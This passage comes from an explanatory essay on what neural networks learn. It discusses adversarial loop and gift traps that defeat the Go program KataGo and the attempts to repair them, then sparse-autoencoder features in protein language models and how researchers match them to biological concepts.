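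Pelrine's success is also an example of a person learning from a machine. KataGo had been in public use for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. People understood surrounded loops well but didn't know that KataGo misjudged them.

### What the programs get wrong

To check that the loop itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop but changed the score by at most one point and did not alter the best next moves or which groups were in danger. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. In a control position where the loop was already broken, a similar change made no such difference inside the network.

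David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network counts the same liberties several times. Information about a group passes from stone to stone through the network's layers. In a loop of stones, unlike a line, it can return to where it started and keep going round, and the network may be unable to distinguish liberties it has already counted from new ones. If a loop has five liberties and the stones surrounding it have seven, counting the loop's liberties twice gives ten, so the loop wrongly appears to be winning the capturing race.

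*natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, an online discussion, compares two ways of defining a group's liberties. The correct definition counts each empty point next to the connected stones once. A simpler procedure moves from stone to stone, counting empty points and never stepping straight back, but keeps no record of where it has been. Both give the same count as long as the group has no loop. Adding a record of visited points makes the counts match for every group, but complicates the procedure.

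This is a problem for the argument that a preference for simplicity leads networks towards an accurate representation. Although the correct definition is simpler to state, the faulty procedure is simpler to compute and almost always gives the right answer in ordinary games. A network under pressure to be simple could easily learn the faulty procedure.

Wu's explanation may be incomplete, though. KataGo's network doesn't have to work out every liberty count, because its developers added a separate calculation that supplies such counts as input. But the current count isn't enough to predict how many liberties a loop will have several moves later, and the network may misjudge that. This would also fit with how late it tends to detect the danger.

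Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that, at layer 26 of about 40, a few channels (sets of units that cover the whole board) responded very differently to positions with and without a loop. Further training on loops changed the same channels. This complicates a claim in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. The network does respond to loops, but evaluates them incorrectly. It seems to have a concept of a safe group that works for most shapes and fails for loops. People don't need a special concept for loops, because a correct understanding of connected stones already covers them.

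### Attempts at repair

A person who loses to the trap could presumably learn to avoid it from one explanation, but KataGo's developers trained the program on examples. From December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of the games KataGo played against itself started from positions with loops, many of which Wu had prepared by hand. The original adversary soon stopped winning when KataGo used even a moderate search. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trap to win 47 per cent of games against the updated KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

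Tseng and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly, each time training new adversaries against the repaired program. The first was KataGo's official training, which by then included more loop positions. The second was nine rounds of attack and defence, in which the researchers trained KataGo to beat each adversary before training the next. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

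| Repair | New attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions, December 2023 version | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 version | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
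| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. After the nine rounds, the program rarely lost to any adversary it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary could hardly beat it when the program searched more positions. But that adversary had needed less than 5 per cent of the computation that went into the program, and its success when the program searched 512 positions shows how little computation someone would need to find a new version of the trap.

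These versions differ in the size of the loop, its place on the board and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the differences subtle and that they barely affect how difficult the trap is to avoid. But each version could be a new problem for the program. A concept, as the chess study defines it, should contain nothing irrelevant, but the repaired programs seem to have learned rules that include irrelevant details of the examples.

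The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one in return. But the adversary has arranged the stones so that this capture would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained with this rule and its input marks the forbidden moves, so it again had the relevant information but did not use it correctly.

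The transformer result makes it less likely that convolution causes the weakness. *Beyond the Board* explains that convolutional networks might struggle with loops larger than the area they process at once, a limit that transformers don't have. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. The transformer was weaker than KataGo, and its developers estimate in *Adversarial policies in Go* that it was "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 positions. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

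They consider training by self-play a likely cause. Large loops are rare in ordinary games, and a program playing itself has the same weakness on both sides. If neither side detects that a loop is in danger, neither tries to capture it, so the program has few chances to learn from the mistake. Training against varied opponents might correct this and would also test the explanation.

### Strength without every human concept

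Besides loops, Go programs have had trouble with ladders, one of the first tactics a beginner learns. A ladder is a chase that runs diagonally across the board, and its outcome depends on whether a stone on the far side blocks its path. Programs often misjudge ladders, especially early in training, and KataGo avoids this only because its developers supplied a separate module that works out how they end. Wang and colleagues also constructed a position that Black can always win by following a simple rule: whenever White plays between two of Black's groups, connect them, and otherwise connect any other two. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the time.

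A program can therefore be far stronger than any person and still lack, or only approximate, concepts that beginners use. Its strength is an average over the positions that usually arise, and most of those don't require the missing concept. Standard tests of its representations could miss the problem for the same reason. If one position in 10,000 contained a large loop, a probe for endangered groups could be wrong about every loop and still be 99.99 per cent accurate. Some of the models of matter described earlier also did well on familiar materials and poorly on large molecules unlike their training data, but in Go researchers can identify fairly precisely which feature of the input causes the failure.

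The failure also makes agreement between models weaker evidence that they are accurate. Wang and colleagues report that people have used the trap to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt as well as KataGo. These programs came from different teams but seem to have converged on a similar mistake. Their training methods are also similar, so the shared mistake is what one would expect if similar training can make models converge whether or not the result is correct.

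The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The adversary played a huge number of games against a KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses, and nobody can train against a frozen copy of a human champion. People may have blind spots that such training would reveal. This weakens any claim that human understanding is more robust in general, but not the narrower finding about loops, which even inexperienced players can judge correctly.

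The blind spot can also mislead players who learn from these programs. If a player spends a move saving an endangered loop, the program might rate the move as wasted, and a measure of decision quality based on the same program would count it as a mistake. Such positions are too rare to change the averages over millions of professional moves, but a player who trusted the program's evaluation of them would learn to misjudge them too.

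## Protein models: features without a name in biology

Players could explain what the Go programs misjudged because people invented Go and know all its rules. Biologists, by contrast, have studied only a small fraction of proteins in detail, so a network trained on millions of proteins could represent patterns that no biologist has described. Biologists have catalogued many parts of proteins by hand, though, which lets researchers estimate how many of a network's patterns already have names.

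### What a model learns from protein sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one per residue. Protein language models learn from these strings. The best-studied one, ESM-2, is trained to predict a hidden 15 per cent or so of the residues from the rest. The training data contain no shapes and no descriptions of what the proteins do.

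A model can predict hidden residues better if it represents the protein's shape and function. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one 80 places further along the chain. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless the other charge changes too, so the two residues tend to change together across related proteins. A model that represents which residues touch can use one to predict the other. Representing function also helps, because evolution rarely preserves changes to the residues that carry out an enzyme's reaction. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) cites evidence that the models mostly store such evolutionary patterns and have not learned the underlying physics.

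Their own experiment confirms that the activations carry information about shape. The program ESMFold predicts a protein's shape from ESM-2's activations. On 17 test proteins, its average error was 3.1 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which rose to 15.1 when the researchers removed the activations. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) examined function in ESM-C, a newer protein language model. A protein's ten nearest neighbours in the model's final layer shared its broad class of function 37 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent by chance.

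### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single units of a network are hard to interpret, partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three, so its value alone doesn't identify the concept. But if inputs usually contain only one concept at a time, the activations lie along three lines, and a method that represents each activation with as few directions as possible can recover the three directions.

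A sparse autoencoder does this for thousands of directions. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, a preprint that later appeared in the journal *Nature Methods*, applied it to the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters:

1. Run the model on 5 million proteins and record the activations x at one layer. Each residue gets a vector of 320 numbers.
2. Pass each vector through an encoder, which multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. The output is 10,240 feature activations, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on.
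3. Reconstruct the original vector from these features. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the activations:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

4. Adjust the encoder, the directions and the constant vector b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, so most features end up at zero for any given residue. A larger λ makes the features sparser and the reconstruction worse. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active features. Both approaches produce a set of directions much like AlphaZero's concept vectors, except that researchers don't need pairs of good and bad examples to find them.

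### Matching features to a catalogue

Training does not give the features names. To find names, Simon and Zou compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked the parts of proteins, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. They tested 433 of these concepts. For each feature and concept, they calculated two quantities:

- precision, the share of residues activating the feature that carry the label
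- recall, the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once

The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If 80 of the 100 residues on which a feature is active are in zinc fingers, its precision is 0.8. If it is active in 30 of the 50 zinc fingers in the data, its recall is 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept if F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

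Recall counted by region can be high even if a feature is active on only a few residues in each region. For example, one feature is active on two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. Its recall is 1 counted by region, but would be 0.011 counted by residue. Counting by region seems right for a feature that reliably detects the domain, but it also means that features marking quite different parts of a domain can all get the same label.

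Single units of ESM-2 matched at most 15 distinct concepts, while the autoencoder's features matched up to 143. At most 46 units in a layer matched a concept, compared with up to 2,548 features, partly because there were 32 times as many features as units. At best, about 14 per cent of units and 25 per cent of features matched. The increase in distinct concepts is better evidence than the increase in matches that the autoencoder separates things that single units mix together.

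The researchers also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological concept, although hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. The biological features must therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

### Larger models and newer ones

Parsan and colleagues repeated the matching on ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters. Its features matched 233 of 476 concepts (49 per cent), while those of the 8-million-parameter model matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The larger model's features matched about three-quarters of the domains but only 5 or 6 of the 37 short motifs.

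This looks like convergence on the concepts biologists use, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The share of concepts matched also depends on the autoencoder. Using the same 8-million-parameter model, Simon and Zou matched 143 of their 433 concepts, a far larger share than Parsan and colleagues found. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot. Parsan and colleagues used 100 active features per residue for both model sizes, which may suit the small model's shorter vectors less well.

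The model might still represent some of the 243 unmatched concepts through combinations of features, none of which passes the F1 test by itself. Training a linear probe for each unmatched concept would show how many the model lacks.

Matching more concepts can still leave most features unexplained. At most 2,677 of the large model's 20,480 features matched a concept, so at least 87 per cent had no label.

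RumiFold shows why the share of labelled features can mislead. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-8B, first to predict protein shapes from ESM-C's activations and then to predict functions. They trained autoencoders at several stages and labelled a feature only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot concept on new proteins better than an untrained set of features did.

| Autoencoder trained on | Features with a label | Domains and motifs matched (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
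|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before function training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after function training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Untrained features | 1.1% | – | – | – |

ESM-C had the most labelled features but matched the fewest concepts, because most of its labelled features detect families of related proteins. RumiFold had fewer labelled features, but more concepts had their own feature. In the untrained control, 1.1 per cent of features received a label, which suggests that few of the labels are due to chance.

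*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another recent autoencoder for ESM-C, whose developers used GPT-5 to write a biological description of each of its 16,384 features. These descriptions don't show that every feature matches a known biological concept, because a language model can describe almost any set of proteins. A description is useful only if it predicts which other proteins activate the feature. Simon and Zou tested this on 1,200 of their own features, using descriptions written by the language model Claude, and found a median correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual activation. Descriptions worked about as well for features with poor Swiss-Prot matches as for features with good ones, so many features without a label are at least coherent.

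### What an unlabelled feature might be

An unlabelled feature could represent a concept biologists lack, but there are more ordinary explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| The database has a gap | Another database or an expert recognises the concept |
| The feature divides a known concept differently | Several features together cover the known concept, or one feature covers several |
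| The autoencoder produced it | It disappears, or changes greatly, when researchers train another autoencoder |
| Biology lacks the concept | It recurs, and predicts measurements that existing labels cannot |

#### Gaps in the database

One feature in InterPLM is active on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot labels this motif in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. The exception has a very similar stretch of sequence, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for it. Simon and Zou found a similar missing label for peptidase S1, a domain of protein-cutting enzymes. The evaluation had counted activations on these unlabeled proteins as errors, so F1 scores understate how well some features match a motif or domain.

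These features match concepts that Swiss-Prot already labels, though some proteins lack the label. Swiss-Prot can also lack a label for a whole concept. For example, another feature detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists know but Swiss-Prot doesn't label. A cluster of three more features had no matching label either, but all three were active on bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one protein that activated a related feature, annotated binding sites were directly next to the residues where the feature was active. From this, Simon and Zou suggested binding sites in similar proteins, but these suggestions still need to be tested.

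The confirmations for the Nudix box and peptidase S1 came from other databases, not from laboratory experiments. They show that the features are useful for finding omissions in a catalogue, but biologists already knew the concepts.

#### Known concepts divided differently

*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) reports four features with the same label, a domain that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. In one protein, two of the features marked different parts of the same group of helices, another marked the connections between two groups, and the last marked a group near the end of the domain. When a protein activated more than one of these features, they usually shared no residues.

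Setlur and colleagues use geometry to tell such features apart. They describe the protein's backbone around each residue with 44 numbers, such as its curvature and how many other residues are nearby, then train a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active. In the fourth of ESM-2's six layers, the classifiers relied on different geometric properties in 78 per cent of the groups of features that shared a label.

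With this method and several others combined, 87 to 95 per cent of features in the three reported layers had a statistically significant annotation. But most of the geometric matches were weak, with 82 to 95 per cent scoring below 0.3 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and a perfect prediction scores 1. The significance test may also be too easy to pass, because it shuffles residues one at a time, while real features are often active on several neighbouring residues. The proportion of features without a name therefore ranges from about 5 to more than 80 per cent, depending on how strong a match has to be.

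A feature can also be broader than a single catalogue entry. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) describes a feature that matched 17 separate motifs, all at the C-terminus, one end of the protein chain. It was active in 96 per cent of proteins with a known motif there, compared with 39 per cent of randomly chosen proteins. The feature seems to represent something like "this protein has a functional tail", which biologists would understand at once, even though the database lists the motifs separately. Some of the 39 per cent may have uncatalogued motifs, since the database has only about 350 entries of all kinds.

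#### Products of the autoencoder

Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that their features may depend on the autoencoder's random starting values and on the sample of proteins they used. They cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that autoencoders trained separately on the same data can learn different features. It is unclear how many features of protein models would recur across autoencoders.

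Hou and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the choice of autoencoder affects which features are found, even when reconstruction is good. They trained a standard autoencoder and a variant, MotifAE, on the same activations of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2. MotifAE's training added a penalty for features that were active on a residue but not on any of its close neighbours. Both reconstructed the activations well, with about 46 active features per residue. But MotifAE's best features separated residues inside a known motif from those outside it with a median AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the standard version.

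A feature found by one autoencoder is weak evidence that the protein model itself divides proteins in that way. The feature can still describe something real, just as habitat and anatomy are both valid ways to sort the same animals.

Researchers could train several autoencoders on one layer and match their features by direction and by the residues that activate them. If labelled features recurred much more often than unlabelled ones, many of the unlabelled ones would probably be noise. But recurrence alone would not make a feature interesting. About 400 of MotifAE's 40,960 features are active almost exclusively on one kind of amino acid, and similar features appeared even in the ESM-2 model with shuffled weights. These single-amino-acid features would probably recur in every autoencoder without revealing anything about biology.

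### Looking for a concept biology lacks

A new protein concept should at least help predict something measurable if, as in the chess study, concepts have to be useful to another learner. MotifAE comes close to meeting this requirement. Hou and colleagues used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect stability to select 1,404 features associated with it. Using only these features, they predicted the effects of mutations in domains not closely related to those used for selection. The median rank correlation with the measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 alone across the full dataset.

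Together, the selected features therefore contain information about stability that generalises to other proteins. But nobody could learn a concept with 1,404 parts, and many of the parts may be familiar. To find a new concept, researchers would have to identify a single feature, or a small group, that still improves the predictions after they account for known motifs, a residue's position in the fold and how rarely the residue changes during evolution.

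Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, looked for single residues instead. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that must withstand heat to be useful. They fine-tuned ESM-2 on the melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies and trained an autoencoder on the fine-tuned model. Some features linked to high melting temperatures marked known causes of stability, such as bonds between cysteines. Others marked residues that nobody had previously identified as stabilising.

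For selected residues, the researchers simulated gradually changing one amino acid into another and calculated how this affected the stability of the fold. The simulations supported some of their hypotheses, but they are still models of proteins and could be wrong. With only 522 examples, a feature might also mark a group of related nanobodies that are stable for another reason. Making the mutated nanobodies and measuring their melting temperatures would test both possibilities.

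The closest comparison with a laboratory result comes from RumiFold, though it involves the model's attention rather than an autoencoder feature. Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to a prediction. The function of the human protein TMEM68 was unknown until 2023, when experiments showed that it makes a type of fat and that changing one particular histidine stops it from doing so. Lu and colleagues had excluded TMEM68 and its relatives from most of RumiFold's training on functions, but a closely related cow protein remained in the last stage, without function or site labels. When RumiFold correctly predicted TMEM68's function, that histidine received 11 per cent of the attention, more than any of the other 323 residues.

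Lu and colleagues say that this is not a discovery, because a comparison with related enzymes would have pointed to the same residue. It is also a single, selected case. Across 369 enzymes, the model's attention distinguished known active sites from other residues only about as well as a much simpler measure, how deeply a residue is buried in the fold. Any feature claimed to mark important residues should be shown to do so better than burial depth does.

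In its written answer, RumiFold predicts that DORIP1, a protein that binds to a dopamine receptor, is an enzyme that cuts other proteins. Nobody has tested this prediction, which depends mainly on one cysteine and, less strongly, on a histidine close to it in the predicted structure. However, the model's separate function classifier gave this activity a low score. A laboratory could test whether DORIP1 cuts other proteins and, if it does, whether changing the two residues stops it. If the prediction is right, it would be a new fact about DORIP1 but not a new concept, since biologists already know of enzymes that use a cysteine to cut proteins.

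#### Does the model use the feature?

A feature could also predict measurements without affecting the model's own predictions. Simon and Zou tested whether ESM-2 uses three features that respond to a pattern in collagen, where every third residue is glycine. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three places later, and increased the features' activation on the glycine only. The predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position rose. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers had changed them. ESM-2 therefore uses the collagen features to predict a repeating pattern.

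When Parsan and colleagues changed a feature linked to water-repelling residues, ESMFold predicted a myoglobin structure with 31.5 per cent more surface exposed to water. The meaning of that feature was already clear. For an unlabelled feature, researchers wouldn't know in advance what effect to look for, but they could compare the model's predictions with and without the feature and look for a pattern in the differences.

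### A prophage feature on new genomes

Even a feature with a plausible name may not mean the same thing in every genome. Developers of Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, reported a feature associated with prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active mainly outside them.

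After smoothing and filtering the signal, Lindsey and colleagues measured the feature's accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. This is respectable for a feature that an autoencoder found without prophage labels. But the average doesn't show that the feature failed on some genomes, and someone who examined only a few genomes where it worked well would have overestimated its reliability. An F1 score calculated over a large mixture of proteins can obscure similar failures, which separate scores for each branch of life would reveal.

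The study also shows that apparent errors rarely turn out to be gaps in the catalogue. The classifiers trained for Evo 2 and other DNA models flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages, each supported by at least two models. A manual review judged 22 likely to be prophages and 92 possible ones. Of the rest, 47 were other kinds of mobile DNA, 113 had only weak signs of a virus and 31 were unlikely to be prophages. Lindsey and colleagues think most of the flagged regions are real mobile elements that resemble prophages. If so, the models may represent a category broader than "prophage", which would be another case of models dividing a known concept differently.

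### Using features to search for unknowns

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some tests on ordinary language models. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. This is unsurprising, because the features are calculated from the activations and lose some of their information. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on the method.

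Peng and colleagues argue that these tests measure the wrong thing. If researchers can already name a concept, they can collect examples and train a classifier for it. They can't do that for a concept they haven't thought of, but an autoencoder gives them candidates to examine. For instance, a researcher could look for features that predict clicks on a headline and find that surprise matters.

Peng and colleagues make clear that "unknown" has a limited meaning here. The researcher in this example knows what surprise is but didn't know that it predicted clicks. The protein studies provide fairly good evidence that autoencoders can find unknowns of this kind. For example, Murakami and colleagues recovered known causes of stability without specifying them in advance. The studies provide much less evidence that autoencoders can find concepts that are new to science.

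Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on ESM-C's features to predict which of seven broad types of reaction an enzyme carries out, leaving out one subclass of enzymes at a time to test it on unfamiliar ones. It identified the correct type for 47.7 per cent of the enzymes in the missing subclass, compared with 26.6 per cent for a classifier that used short fragments of the sequence. Random guessing would get 14.3 per cent, but a fairer baseline might be to always pick the largest type, which made up 23 per cent of the dataset. The features therefore carry information that applies beyond the subclasses used to train the classifier. However, the broad types of reaction were all known, and ESM-C had probably learned from sequences in the missing subclasses.

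They also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood microbial proteins that may be enzymes. They found these by searching existing domain labels for keywords, which does not test whether the autoencoder's features can find new enzymes.

Automatic descriptions can also make new concepts harder to find. Setlur and colleagues note that descriptions written by language models depend on what scientists have already published about the proteins. A language model asked to describe a new concept may therefore give it the nearest familiar name, making the feature look explained. In Simon and Zou's test, Claude also had database information about the proteins whose activation it was predicting, which favours descriptions in terms of known families. A stricter test would use recently discovered proteins and provide only their sequences and structures. Features that respond consistently to these proteins,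 but whose descriptions fail to predict the response, would be good candidates for laboratory work.
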